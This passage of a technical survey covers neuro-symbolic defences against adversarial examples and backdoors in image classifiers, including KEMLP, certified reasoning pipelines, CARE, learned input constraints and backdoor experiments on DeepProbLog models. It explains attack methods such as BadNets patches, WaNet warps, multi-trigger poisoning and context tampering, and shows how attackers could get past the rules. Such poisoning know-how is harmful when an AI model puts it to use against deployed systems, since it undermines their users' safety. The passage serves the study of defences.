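Finally, a reasoning layer can compute the output from the predictions and the rules together. Some systems treat the original classifier's answer as one piece of evidence among several. Others, such as those written in DeepProbLog, a language that combines neural networks with logic programs, derive the output from recognised concepts alone.

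### Weighing a classifier against an octagon

Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, kept the original classifier and added a reasoning layer. Their pipeline, KEMLP, adds detectors for simpler properties such as shape, and connects them to the classifier's answer through two kinds of rule. Under a permissive rule such as "octagon ⇒ stop", a detected property counts in favour of a class, while under a preventative rule such as "stop ⇒ octagon", a missing property counts against it.

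Detectors make mistakes, so each rule has a weight instead of being absolute. Let o be the final answer (1 for "stop", 0 for anything else), s* the main classifier's answer, s_i the findings of the permissive detectors and s_j those of the preventative ones. Then

P(o) ∝ exp(b_o + w*·[o = s*] + Σ w_i·[s_i ⇒ o] + Σ w_j·[o ⇒ s_j]),

where a bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. An implication is false only when its left side is true and its right side false. Subtracting the exponent for o = 0 from the exponent for o = 1 gives the log-odds of "stop":

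b ± w* + Σ w_i s_i − Σ w_j (1 − s_j).

The sign before w* is plus if the main classifier predicts "stop" and minus if it doesn't, and b is the difference between the two bias terms. Log-odds of z correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose a sticker makes the main classifier miss a stop sign. The classifier's answer has a weight of 2, the octagon rule has a weight of 3, and b is zero.

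| Octagon detector | Rules in use | Log-odds of "stop" | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | −2 | 0.12 |
| Finds an octagon | Octagon ⇒ stop | −2 + 3 = 1 | 0.73 |
| Fooled, finds none | Octagon ⇒ stop | −2 | 0.12 |
| Fooled, finds none | Octagon ⇒ stop, and stop ⇒ octagon | −2 − 3 = −5 | 0.007 |

With a working detector, the system recovers the right answer. If the attacker fools the detector too, the permissive rule holds whatever the answer is, so it has no effect and the system is back at 0.12. With a preventative rule of weight 3, the missing octagon counts as evidence against a stop sign, so the system gives the wrong answer with more confidence than the classifier would alone.

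The preventative rule helps against the opposite attack. If the classifier mistakes a speed-limit sign for a stop sign, its answer adds 2 and the missing octagon subtracts 3, which lowers the probability of "stop" from 0.88 to 0.27.

These weights correspond to error rates. A classifier that is right 88% of the time has a weight of about 2, since ln(0.88/0.12) is about 2. If a detector finds an octagon on 80% of stop signs and 4% of other signs, a detection is 20 times as likely on a stop sign, so its weight is ln 20, or about 3. Adding these weights is valid only if the classifier and the detectors make independent errors once the true label is known. Gürel and colleagues assume this separately for clean and attacked inputs.

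Weights chosen from clean data would give the main classifier too much influence. It was right on 99.38% of clean signs, which corresponds to a weight of about 5.1. Detecting an octagon, with a weight of 3, couldn't overrule it, and the stickered stop sign would score −2.1, a probability of 0.11 that it is a stop sign. The researchers therefore flipped the classifier's answer at random in a chosen share of the training cases, which in effect set the assumed frequency of attacks. A defender against backdoors would need a similar correction, because a backdoored network is also very accurate on clean data.

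They also prove that more detectors help. Take a main classifier that is always right on clean inputs and always wrong on attacked ones, with n permissive and n preventative detectors. A permissive detector can vote only for "stop" and a preventative one only against it. Let α be the chance that a detector votes when its vote would be right, and ε the chance that it votes when its vote would be wrong. If clean and attacked inputs have the same α and ε, accuracy over both is at least

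1 − exp(−n(α − ε)²).

With α = 0.8 and ε = 0.3, ten detectors of each kind guarantee 92% and twenty guarantee 99%. These figures use n in the exponent instead of the paper's 2n, because its proof counts n independent votes where there are 2n. The guarantee assumes that the attack leaves the detectors as reliable as before, but a determined attacker would try to make them less reliable.

### KEMLP on traffic signs

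The tests used 12 kinds of German traffic sign, with 3,888 test images and 18 detectors besides the main classifier. GrabCut, an older non-neural method, first separates the sign from its background. Some detectors then receive only the pixels of the sign's border, and others only the outline of its contents, such as an arrow or the digits "50". Six kinds of sign can be identified by their border alone. For the other six, the permissive rule relies on the contents.

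The table compares the accuracy of an ordinary classifier with and without the rules.

| Test | Classifier alone | With KEMLP |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 99.38% | 98.28% |
| Stickers on 40 stop signs | 5% | 87.5% |
| Every pixel changed by up to 8 of 255 levels | 43.13% | 71.76% |
| Every pixel changed by up to 32 levels | 3.63% | 26.13% |
| Up to 8 levels, computed against a copy of the whole pipeline | 60.52% | 76.18% |
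| Up to 32 levels, computed against a copy of the whole pipeline | 24.28% | 37.50% |

Adversarial training is the usual defence against small pixel changes. A classifier trained on changes of up to 8 levels was 71.76% accurate against attacks of that size, but only 93.72% accurate on clean images. Adding the rules to this classifier raised its accuracy to 81.58% under attack and 96.79% on clean images, so the two defences work well together.

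A well-informed attacker could mount stronger attacks than the ones tested. For most tests, the researchers computed the changes against the main classifier alone. Because parts of the pipeline, such as GrabCut, have no gradients, they attacked the whole pipeline by training a single network to imitate its answers and computing the changes against that network. With changes of up to 8 levels, this did less damage than attacking the main classifier directly (76.18% against 71.76%), so the imitation was probably a poor guide to the pipeline's weaknesses. An attacker could instead try to mislead GrabCut or draw a false border.

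The tables also use whichever assumed attack rate gave the best results for each kind of test, whereas a real defender has to choose one in advance. The researchers still report consistent gains with the rate fixed at one half. They tested only 12 of the dataset's 43 kinds of sign because designing detectors and rules for all of them would have taken too much work.

### Passing a certificate through the rules

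KEMLP's experiments measure accuracy under particular attacks. In *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) instead looked for a proof that no small change to an input can alter the final output much. In their pipeline, neural networks called "sensors" each give the probability of one fact, and a reasoning component combines these probabilities.

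The proof has two steps. The defender first bounds how far a change to the input can move each sensor's probability, using an existing method such as randomised smoothing. Then the defender works out how far the final output can move when every sensor's probability stays within its bound.

Suppose the input is a speed-limit sign. A stop-sign sensor gives it a probability of 0.25 and an octagon sensor 0.05. If a sensor uses smoothing with noise of standard deviation σ, a change of size C can raise its probability p to at most

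Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + C/σ),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. With C = σ, the stop-sign sensor can reach 0.63 and the octagon sensor 0.26. The stop-sign sensor alone could therefore give the wrong answer.

For the reasoning step, Yang and colleagues mainly use a Markov logic network, which is a set of weighted rules about statements that are true or false. Each combination of true and false values for the statements is a possible world. For every possible world, the network multiplies the world's weight by e^w for each rule of weight w that holds there. The table shows this calculation for the worst-case sensor values and the rule "stop ⇒ octagon", which has a weight of 3, so e^w is about 20.1.

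| Possible world | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Stop, octagon | 0.63 × 0.26 × 20.1 | 3.29 |
| Stop, no octagon (breaks the rule) | 0.63 × 0.74 | 0.47 |
| No stop, octagon | 0.37 × 0.26 × 20.1 | 1.93 |
| No stop, no octagon | 0.37 × 0.74 × 20.1 | 5.50 |

The two worlds with a stop sign account for 3.76 of the total weight of 11.19, so the probability of "stop" is 0.34. Raising either sensor's value always raises this probability, which makes 0.34 the maximum. The system provably won't report a stop sign, even if the attacker changes both sensors' values as far as the limits allow.

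Two statements give only four worlds, but 30 give more than a billion. Computing the output of a general Markov logic network is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, which nobody knows how to do efficiently.

Certifying the output is no easier, because anyone who could do it could also count. Let Z₁ be the total weight of the worlds where the answer is "stop" and Z₀ the weight of the rest. Add a new parameter β that multiplies the "stop" worlds by e^β, so that the probability of "stop" becomes

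e^β Z₁ / (Z₀ + e^β Z₁).

This probability reacts most strongly to small changes in β when the two sides balance, at β = ln(Z₀/Z₁). Someone with a reliable test of robustness can find that point by trying different values of β, and then calculate the original probability without counting directly. If the two sides balance at β = 2, then Z₀/Z₁ is about 7.4 and the original probability is 1/8.4, or 0.12.

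The result is about the general case, so a small or simply connected set of rules can still be manageable. When a computer can calculate the rules' exact output, the researchers limit Z₁ and the total weight separately. The resulting bound is safe but may be loose. For Bayesian networks shaped like a binary tree, where each fact depends directly on at most two others, they find the exact worst case by working up the tree.

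For PrimateNet, a set of primate pictures taken from ImageNet, the rules specified which species belong to which group and which categories exclude each other. The researchers report certified robustness above 50% when an attacker could change the image by up to 0.5 (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes) and affect half of the sensors. Limiting the attacker to half of the sensors favours the defence if they all look at the same image, because an altered image could then affect all of them.

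They also tested a system that extracts facts from stock-market news, with a rule that the reported prices must agree with the reported rise or fall. Certified robustness was almost 100% with every sensor under attack, as long as no sensor's confidence moved by more than 0.5. This gives little indication of how much of an article an attacker could rewrite, because the limit applies to the sensors' outputs, not the text.

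### CARE and approximate reasoning

*CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) trains another network to approximate this kind of reasoning, which makes it practical for larger sets of rules. Bo Li and Ce Zhang worked on this system and the previous two, so the three sets of results are not independent.

CARE's approximation uses a graph convolutional network, which passes information along the connections of a graph. Each prediction is a node, and each rule connects the predictions it involves. The rules give attributes ("a panda is furry"), place classes in a hierarchy ("a chihuahua is a dog") or exclude combinations ("no animal is both a panda and a dolphin"). Computing time grows in proportion to the number of connections instead of doubling with every new statement. Training alternates between fitting the graph network to the current rule weights and adjusting the rule weights to fit the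 network's estimates.

CARE also obtains its certificate differently, by applying randomised smoothing to the whole pipeline and taking a vote over the final answers instead of following changes through the rules. The certified limit on changes to the input has the same form as RAB's limit for a single poisoned image. It holds for any classifier, so a poor approximation of the reasoning may reduce accuracy but can't invalidate the certificate.

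The next table compares CARE with the best earlier certified defence that the researchers tested. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that get the right label and provably keep it under any change within the limit.

| Dataset | Source of the rules | Permitted change | Best earlier defence | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal photographs (AwA2) | Attributes and a hierarchy of animals | 2.0 | 36.0% | 61.8% |
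| Pictures of words (Word50) | The letters of known words | 0.5 | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| German traffic signs | Shapes and contents | 0.4 | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| PDF malware | Typical features of harmless and malicious files | 7 altered features | 22.6% | 54.5% |

The gain was largest on the word pictures, where the rules are very informative. A system that reads four letters of a known word correctly can often work out the fifth. On traffic signs the gain was about one percentage point, perhaps because the earlier defence already did well at that limit. Zhang and colleagues say that an ensemble of extra networks without rules doesn't achieve the same improvement, which suggests that the knowledge itself matters. However, someone has to provide this knowledge by labelling training pictures with attributes such as "furry".

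### Learning the rules from data

People can easily write rules for traffic signs, but not for every task. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) learned rules automatically for data about network connections and phishing websites. These rules apply to the input itself. Any grid of pixels is a possible picture, but a record of a network connection can't combine the UDP protocol with flags that exist only in TCP, so a system can discard a record that does.

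The learning procedure begins with every rule it can express and deletes each one that a real example breaks. Suppose the data contain the network services SSH and DNS running over TCP, and DNS and NTP running over UDP. DNS over UDP breaks the rule "UDP is only for NTP", so the procedure deletes that rule. The remaining rules include "TCP is only for SSH or DNS" and "UDP is only for DNS or NTP", so the system would reject SSH over UDP.

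To avoid overstating the benefit, Sheatsley and colleagues assumed the worst-case attacker, the one the rules restrict least. They therefore learned only the most general kind of rule, which allows as many inputs as possible. This produced 5,330 rules for the network data and 1,995 for the phishing data.

They then ran a standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), that did not take the rules into account. Up to 82% of its adversarial examples broke at least one rule. The researchers used a logic solver to try to repair these examples by changing up to a fifth of their features. Many repaired examples no longer fooled the classifier, and about 40% of the phishing examples could not be repaired. When the researchers counted every example that still broke a rule as a successful defence, enforcing the rules restored up to 34% of the model's accuracy.

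An attacker who plans for the rules breaks them less often. The researchers designed an attack that changes one influential feature at a time to disturb fewer relations. After ten steps, at most 10% of its examples broke a rule, compared with nearly 60% for PGD, and the solver could repair almost all of them. The high rejection rate for PGD therefore overstates the protection against an adaptive attacker.

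The check also has drawbacks. Rules learned from the training data alone rejected 1.7% of unaltered test records in the network data and 0.45% in the phishing data. The time needed to learn rules grows exponentially with the number of features, so the researchers reduced the network data from 41 features to 11, which lowered the classifier's accuracy from 77% to 70%.

### From altered inputs to poisoned training

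All four projects tested inputs that an attacker altered at run time. None poisoned training data or planted a backdoor, so their figures don't measure a reduction in backdoor attack success rate (ASR).

KEMLP's reasoning also applies to backdoors that affect only the main classifier. Its calculation uses the classifier's answer and doesn't depend on the cause of any mistake, so detecting an octagon is equally strong evidence against a wrong answer whether a backdoor or an adversarial example caused it. The stickered stop signs are the closest match to the BadNets attack, and the rules raised accuracy on them from 5% to 87.5%. The border detectors never receive the pixels in the middle of the sign, so a sticker there can't activate a backdoor in them unless it disrupts GrabCut.

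The independence assumption is harder to apply to backdoors. If a customer buys the classifier and the detectors from one supplier, or trains them all on the same poisoned pictures, a single trigger may work on all of them. If the networks and their training data came from independent sources, the attacker would have to compromise each network separately.

Smoothing certificates still cover small triggers in a backdoored network, but most visible triggers are too large. In a colour image, a white patch of 4 by 4 pixels on a black background changes 48 colour values by 1 each, so its size is √48, or about 6.9. CARE's limits were 2.0 for animals and 0.4 for traffic signs.

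Rules about valid inputs also restrict backdoor triggers, since a network traffic record that breaks a protocol's rules is suspicious whatever the attacker's purpose. But they probably restrict backdoors less than adversarial examples. An attacker planting a backdoor can choose an unusual but valid combination of features and train the model to respond to it, whereas an adversarial example depends on finding a change that already fools a clean model, and that change may break a rule.

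## Measured backdoor attacks on a neuro-symbolic model

In *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in neuro-symbolic models. They trained these models and matching ordinary networks on the same poisoned data, then compared how often the triggers worked. The neuro-symbolic models' rules completely blocked attacks on some target labels and left other labels as exposed as they were without the rules. A defender can use the rules alone to largely predict which labels are exposed, but only if the attacker uses a single trigger and can't tamper with the other information the rules use.

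### How DeepProbLog computes an answer

The neuro-symbolic models use DeepProbLog (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018). It extends ProbLog, a language for logic programs whose facts have probabilities, by letting neural networks supply some of those probabilities.

Their standard example adds two handwritten digits. For each picture, the network gives a probability to every digit from 0 to 9, and a one-line rule defines the answer as the sum of the two digits. To find the probability of an answer, the program takes every pair of digits with that sum, multiplies the two probabilities in each pair, and adds the results. Suppose the network gives the first picture a probability of 0.8 for "3" and 0.2 for "5", and the second 0.6 for "4" and 0.4 for "2". The sum 7 can come from 3 + 4 or 5 + 2, so its probability is

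0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56.

The training data contain the correct sums but no labels for individual digits. If the correct sum gets too low a probability, the program calculates which digit probabilities should rise, and gradient descent adjusts the network to raise them.

Corallo and colleagues replaced the second picture with a number c that the system receives as plain data, which they call the context. If z is the concept that the network recognises in picture x, the probability of answer y is

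P(y | x, c) = Σ_z p(z | x) · [z and c give y],

where the bracket is again 1 if true and 0 if false. The network sees only the picture, and the program combines its answer with the context. If c is 4 and the label is 7, the picture must show a 3, so the label tells the network exactly how to read it. A false label on a triggered picture can teach the network a wrong reading just as precisely.

### Tasks, triggers and attacker

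The experiments covered four tasks.

| Task | What the network recognises | Context | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | A handwritten digit | A second digit | The sum |
| Multiplication | A handwritten digit | A second digit | The product |
| Clothing | An item of clothing | A second item | The type of the first item |
| Driving | 21 yes-or-no facts about a traffic scene | None | Yes or no for forward, stop, left and right |

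In the clothing task, the program accepts an answer only if the two items suit the same season and are worn on different parts of the body. The driving scenes come from *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), a collection of tests for systems that combine learning with rules.

The ordinary network has the same visual encoder as the neuro-symbolic model and receives the same inputs, including the context, but it has a trained output layer instead of the logic program. Both models were trained on the same data with the same settings, so a difference in attack success rate (ASR) should come from how each turns the encoder's output into an answer.

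The attacker supplies the training data and can alter pictures and their final labels, but not the context, the program or the training procedure. The researchers poisoned 10% of the examples and used four triggers: the BadNets patch, WaNet's warp, FTrojan's frequency change and ReFool's reflection. ReFool normally leaves labels correct, but the researchers changed them to match the other attacks. They ran each experiment with five random seeds and averaged the results.

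### Attacks with a chosen target

The table shows the ASR for the BadNets patch, which was usually the most effective trigger.

| Task | Target | Ordinary network | Neuro-symbolic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0 | 99.9% | 7.9% |
| Addition | 9 | 99.8% | 9.8% |
| Addition | 13 | 99.9% | 10.1% |
| Multiplication | 0 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Multiplication | 13 | 59.9% | 0% |
| Multiplication | 24 | 80.7% | 10.0% |
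| Clothing | Bag | 99.9% | 81.6% |
| Clothing | T-shirt | 99.4% | 58.8% |
| Driving | Forward | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| Driving | No action | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Driving | Forward and stop | 99.7% | 0% |

On the addition task, no trigger achieved an attack success rate above 10.1% on the neuro-symbolic model. On multiplication, the protection depends on the attacker's target. If the network reads a triggered picture as 0, the product is 0 whatever the other digit is, so the rules offer no protection against that target. But an attacker can't make the program output 13, because no two digits have that product.

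The driving rules allow "forward" only when the network detects no reason to stop, and "stop" only when it detects one, so the program never outputs both. Neither "forward and stop" nor "no action" occurred in the clean driving data, yet the attack targeting "no action" succeeded 99.3% of the time. The rules therefore blocked "forward and stop" for being contradictory rather than for being absent from the clean data.

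The protection didn't reduce accuracy in the arithmetic tasks. The neuro-symbolic models classified about 98% to 99% of clean inputs correctly, slightly more than the ordinary networks. In driving, both kinds of model usually got all four actions right in about 83% of clean scenes.

The ordinary network's ASR of 59.9% for a target product of 13 is an average over runs that differed widely. The standard deviation is 48.9 percentage points, which is what three complete successes and two complete failures would give. The paper's text reports an ASR of 84% or more for this network and target under all attacks, which contradicts its table. The neuro-symbolic model's ASR of zero is still reliable because it follows from the program.

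FTrojan failed to plant a working backdoor in either model on the arithmetic tasks. With the same settings, it had an average ASR of 60.4% on plain digit recognition, though this varied widely between runs. On the clothing task, it often worked but reduced the neuro-symbolic models' clean accuracy from about 93% to between 77% and 83%, which an owner might notice.

Corallo and colleagues define ASR to exclude inputs whose correct answer is already the target, but their published figures for the arithmetic tasks seem to include them. In FTrojan's failures on the ordinary network, the reported ASR was close to the share of digit pairs that already give the target answer. It was 1.0% for a sum of 0, 10.2% for 9 and 5.9% for 13, and of the 100 possible pairs, one adds up to 0, ten to 9 and six to 13. For a product of 0, which 19 pairs give, the ASR was 19.0%.

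An ASR of about 10% for a sum of 9 is therefore no higher than an ineffective trigger would produce. For a sum of 13, the same ASR is clearly above the 6% expected without a working trigger. With WaNet, the neuro-symbolic model's ASR for a sum of 0 was only 1.0%, so the attack seems to have had no effect.

### Attacks that only need a wrong answer

For the untargeted attacks, the researchers changed each poisoned example's label to the next one in the list and counted any wrong answer as a success. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR) for the ordinary network, then for the neuro-symbolic model.

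| Task | BadNets | WaNet | ReFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 98.4% / 92.6% | 55.6% / 86.4% | 82.0% / 83.2% |
| Multiplication | 79.8% / 51.6% | 83.3% / 0.6% | 91.2% / 12.7% |
| Clothing | 99.7% / 78.3% | 98.3% / 73.8% | 97.6% / 76.3% |
| Driving | 94.6% / 95.7% | 44.1% / 42.9% | 83.2% / 81.5% |

The neuro-symbolic model also did much worse than the ordinary network against WaNet, though the size of the gap depends on how strongly the attacker warps the picture. In validation tests with the original warp, the ASR was 50.2% for the ordinary network and 84.7% for the neuro-symbolic model. Doubling the warp's strength raised these figures to 85.8% and 88.1%. The neuro-symbolic model may have learned the faint warp more easily.

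The rules don't hinder this attack, because the network only has to read the digit as one higher to raise the sum by one, whatever the context. For example, a 5 with a context of 8 should give 13, but reading the 5 as a 6 gives 14. This works for every digit except 9.

With multiplication, however, most of the poisoned labels match no digit that the network could learn to report. For example, the correct answer for a 3 with a context of 4 is 12. The next number is 13 and the next possible product is 14, but neither is a multiple of 4. Corallo and colleagues likewise attribute the low ASR to the difficulty of finding a mapping that satisfies the rules, and link this to the large number of possible outputs.

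The multiplication model is still easy to disrupt. The targeted WaNet attack made it answer 0 for 96.3% of triggered inputs. Since 0 is the correct answer for about 19% of inputs, roughly 77% of the answers must have been wrong. An attacker who wants any wrong answer can use this attack instead, so the 0.6% in the table is low because the poisoned labels were poorly chosen.

### Reachability

Corallo and colleagues use a measure called reachability to explain why the ASR varies so much between targets. It is the largest share of inputs for which one fixed triggered concept can produce the target label under the rules. For a target y_t,

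R(y_t) = max_z Σ_c π(c) · [z and c give y_t],

where π(c) is the share of test inputs with context c. The defender picks a concept z, adds up the shares of all contexts in which z leads to the target, and repeats this for every other concept. The largest total is the reachability.

If contexts are equally common, a sum of 13 has a reachability of 10%. An attacker who makes the network read every triggered picture as 5 gets 13 only when the context is 8, and any other digit also gives 13 in at most one context. A product of 0 has a reachability of 100%, because reading the picture as 0 gives that product in every context. In driving there is no context, so reachability is either 100% or 0%.

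In the clothing task, only the concept "T-shirt" can lead to the answer "T-shirt". The published results for each context show when the rules allow that answer.

| Context | Test inputs | T-shirt allowed? | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trousers | 1,745 | Yes | 99.7% |
| Sandal | 854 | Yes | 99.8% |
| Sneaker | 1,223 | Yes | 100% |
| Bag | 1,705 | Yes | 100% |
| The other six items | 3,767 | No | 0% |

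The four permitted contexts account for 5,527 of 9,294 inputs, so

R(T-shirt) = 5,527/9,294 = 59.5%.

The BadNets patch reached 58.8%, almost the maximum the rules allow. For bags, which the rules exclude only when the context is another bag, the same calculation gives a maximum of 7,585/9,276, or 81.8%, and the attack reached 81.6%.

The paper's summary table gives slightly different values, 60.5% for T-shirts and 81.2% for bags, which puts the ASR for bags slightly above the published limit. The mix of contexts probably varied a little between runs, so a defender shouldn't rely on these figures to the exact percentage point.

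An attacker who doesn't know how common each context is can assume they are all equally common. For T-shirts, this gives an estimated ASR of 4/10, or 40%. The paper presents this estimate as an approximate upper limit, but the attack achieved a much higher ASR because trousers and bags occur more often than other contexts. A defender therefore needs the real frequencies.

The paper compares reachability with an attack success rate (ASR) averaged over all four attacks, including the failed FTrojan ones. For a product of 0, reachability is 100% but the average ASR is 76.6%. Without FTrojan, the average rises to 95.8%, much closer to the limit. The comparison also gives driving averages of 61% to 68% for the three reachable targets, but the detailed results average 83% to 85%.

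### The network still learns the trigger

When the researchers plotted the network's latent representations, triggered pictures formed a separate cluster even in models where the attack had a low ASR. The cluster was already visible with 1% of the training data poisoned, a lower rate than in the ordinary network, and became tighter as the poisoning rate rose. Such plots compress many dimensions into two, so they are weak evidence by themselves.

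The results at different poisoning rates support the same conclusion. With a target sum of 13 and 2% of the data poisoned, the ordinary network's ASR was 5.9%, the level of a failed attack, while the neuro-symbolic model's was 8.4%, close to its limit of about 10%. With 5% poisoned, the ordinary network's ASR rose to 97.2%, but the neuro-symbolic model's rose only to 10.1%. The neuro-symbolic model seems to have learned the trigger from less poisoned data, but the rules limited how often it produced the target.

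The strongest evidence is that an attack with a sum of 0 as its target succeeded 96.6% of the time when the context was 0 and never in any other context. The context is not an input to the network, so the network must have classified almost all triggered pictures as 0 in the other contexts too.

Most of the model's answers on triggered inputs were therefore wrong. A triggered 7 with a context of 4 should give 11, but if the network classifies the 7 as 0, the program outputs 4. That error doesn't count towards the ASR because the attacker's target was 0. About 10% of the pictures really show a 0, so the trigger must have caused wrong answers for roughly 87% of inputs, even though the ASR was below 10%. Accuracy on triggered inputs would have shown this directly, but the paper doesn't report it for the targeted attacks.

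For a sum of 9, the network didn't consistently classify the picture as the same digit. The attack succeeded 30.3% of the time with a context of 4, which requires classifying the picture as a 5. It succeeded 23.1% of the time with a context of 1, which requires an 8, and only 0.3% of the time with a context of 0, which requires a 9. If the trigger had no effect, each figure would be about 10%.

The poisoned labels explain this confusion. The attacker labelled every poisoned example 9, whatever its context. When the context is 4, this label trains the network to classify the trigger as 5, but when the context is 1, it trains the network to classify the trigger as 8. The attack therefore trains the network on ten contradictory values for the same trigger.

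### Several triggers instead of one

The reachability limit assumes that a trigger makes the network output the same concept for every input, as Corallo and colleagues acknowledge when they define it. An attacker with several triggers can get around the limit, although Corallo and colleagues describe it as holding for any attack.

Suppose the attacker plants a separate trigger for each digit and can see the context before choosing which trigger to use. To get a sum of 9, the attacker uses the trigger for 7 when the context is 2 and the trigger for 4 when the context is 5. Every context from 0 to 9 has a suitable digit, so the attack could always succeed. The limit for this attacker is

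Σ_c π(c) · max_z [z and c give y_t].

The only change from reachability is that the maximum is inside the sum, because the attacker can choose a concept separately for each context. The next table compares the two limits when all contexts are equally common. The last column is calculated from the rules, and nobody has tested it.

| Task | Target | One trigger | A trigger for each digit, and a known context |
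|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| Addition | 9 | 10% | 100% |
| Addition | 13 | 10% | 60% |
| Multiplication | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Multiplication | 13 | 0% | 0% |
| Multiplication | 24 | 10% | 40% |
| Multiplication | 81 | 10% | 10% |

Extra triggers raise the limit for a sum of 13 to 60%, because that sum is possible only when the context is between 4 and 9. They don't change the limit for a product of 13, which is impossible in every context, or the limits for clothing, where only one concept leads to each answer.

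Earlier attacks on ordinary networks suggest that planting this many triggers is realistic. Doan, Lao and Li (2022), in *Marksman Backdoor*, trained a second network that produces a faint pattern for whichever class the attacker wants. They tested it on handwritten digits and three other image datasets, and reported an ASR of 100% in several experiments. Their attacker controls the training run, unlike the attacker in the DeepProbLog study. They also found that planting a different patch for each class reduced either clean accuracy or the ASR too much. *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (2022) describes an attack with several triggers and targets that only requires poisoning the data.

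In DeepProbLog, the attacker would also have to teach the network each trigger through the final answers, since the training data contain no digit labels. This should be possible if the poisoned labels follow the rules. Pictures with the trigger for 7 would get the label 9 when the context is 2 and 12 when it is 5, so the network would learn from every label to read that trigger as 7.

In a bachelor's thesis, *The Effect of Adverserial Attacks on Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, Langeveld (2025) tested this kind of labelling with one trigger in the original two-picture task. A patch on one picture was meant to make the network read it as 0, and the poisoned sums matched that reading. For example, a triggered 1 plus a 4 was labelled 4 instead of 5. The ASR rose from 76% to 100% after Langeveld tuned the patch and the poisoning rate, but this tuning assumed an attacker with control over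 training. Clean accuracy was 92% in the tuned attack, compared with 99% for the best clean model. The evidence is limited because Langeveld had time for only a few runs, but it suggests that DeepProbLog can learn a trigger for a particular digit from sums alone.

### Filters and trusted context

The study would have been more informative with a third model, an ordinary network plus a filter that removes impossible answers. Such a filter would block both "forward and stop" and a product of 13, as DeepProbLog does. In the clothing task, the program only removes incompatible items and rescales the remaining probabilities, so a filter should give nearly the same protection.

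A filter wouldn't stop an attack that targets a sum of 9, because 9 is possible in every context. DeepProbLog limits this attack because its network doesn't receive the context and so can't adjust its digit to fit. The ordinary network also receives the context, so it can learn to answer 9 whenever the trigger is present. Separating the network from the context therefore adds protection beyond that of the rules, but an attacker who sees the context and has several triggers can choose the one whose digit fits.

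An attacker who can change the context needs only one trigger. If the trigger makes the network read a 5, setting the context to 4 always gives 9. In the clothing task, changing the context to "trousers" makes "T-shirt" an acceptable answer. Even an attacker who controls the context cannot produce a product of 13. Corallo and colleagues exclude such attacks because they would amount to an ordinary backdoor in the network, so a defender has to ask where the context comes from.

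In the original addition task, the second digit also comes from a picture, so the attacker may be able to put triggers in both. If the network classifies one trigger as 4 and the other as 5, the sum will always be 9. In the thesis *Towards Benchmarking the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Learning against Data Poisoning Backdoor Attacks*, Guranda (2025) tested triggers in one or both pictures on logic tensor networks, which use rules to guide training. Guranda reports that BadNets attacks generally succeeded on simple addition. The thesis used only one random seed and counted an attack as successful when the network classified the triggered digit as 1, so its figures aren't comparable with those for chosen sums. Andrea Agiollo, a co-author of the 2026 study, supervised both theses.

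The driving task has no trusted context, because all 21 facts come from the same picture. A trigger can therefore alter everything the rules use, so the rules can block only contradictory combinations of actions. Corallo and colleagues suggest adding trusted information to such tasks. If the program also had map data showing that the car was at a stop line, a rule could forbid "forward" there, and the attacker would have to tamper with both the map and the picture.

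## Attacks on the concepts, the detectors and the rules

The attacker in the DeepProbLog experiments could alter pictures and final answers but not the context or the program. Defenders of other systems may be unable to protect the context and the program. Concepts can be wrong even without an attacker, because a network can satisfy every rule and still misidentify the concepts in its input.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

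*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) calls this a reasoning shortcut: the system's answers are accurate and follow the rules, but its concepts don't have their intended meaning. The main example is a car that must stop whenever there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that learns only from the correct actions may report pedestrians as red lights and red lights as pedestrians. Suppose someone then installs the network in an ambulance, which in an emergency may pass a red light but must still stop for pedestrians. Each cell in the last two columns gives the correct action, followed by the action the car takes.

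| In the scene | Network reports | Ordinary rule | Ambulance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go / go | Go / go |
| Red light | Pedestrian | Stop / stop | Go / stop |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop / stop | Stop / go |
| Both | Both | Stop / stop | Stop / stop |

The car makes no mistakes under the ordinary rule, so its accuracy doesn't reveal the swap. More training data wouldn't help, because the four rows already cover every combination. However, the same network makes the car drive at pedestrians under the ambulance rule.

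The ambiguity arises when several combinations of concepts lead to the same answer. If a network learns addition only from 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, it can read the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) shows that correct answers alone can't, in general, identify the correct concepts, and *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) argues that the problem extends well beyond DeepProbLog. The ambiguity also undermines formal verification. If the network reports a pedestrian when it sees a red light, a proof that the car always stops when the network reports a pedestrian shows only that the car stops at red lights.

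Corallo and colleagues suggest that an attacker could exploit such shortcuts, but don't test this. A malicious trainer might, for example, make the swap happen only when a trigger is present. The car would still stop correctly under the ordinary rule, so even a test with the real trigger wouldn't reveal the swap until the customer adopted the ambulance rule. Checking the concepts on a few labelled pictures would expose a permanent swap but not one that depends on a trigger. The attack would be harder for someone who can change only the final answers, because "stop" is correct for both concepts and so doesn't push the network towards either reading.

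### Attributes as a trigger

Labelling the concepts in the training data removes much of this ambiguity. A concept bottleneck model learns from such labels. One network, g, predicts named attributes from a picture, such as a bird's bill shape and wing colour, and a second, f, predicts the species from those attributes alone. For a picture x with attributes c_j and species y, training minimises the sum over all examples of

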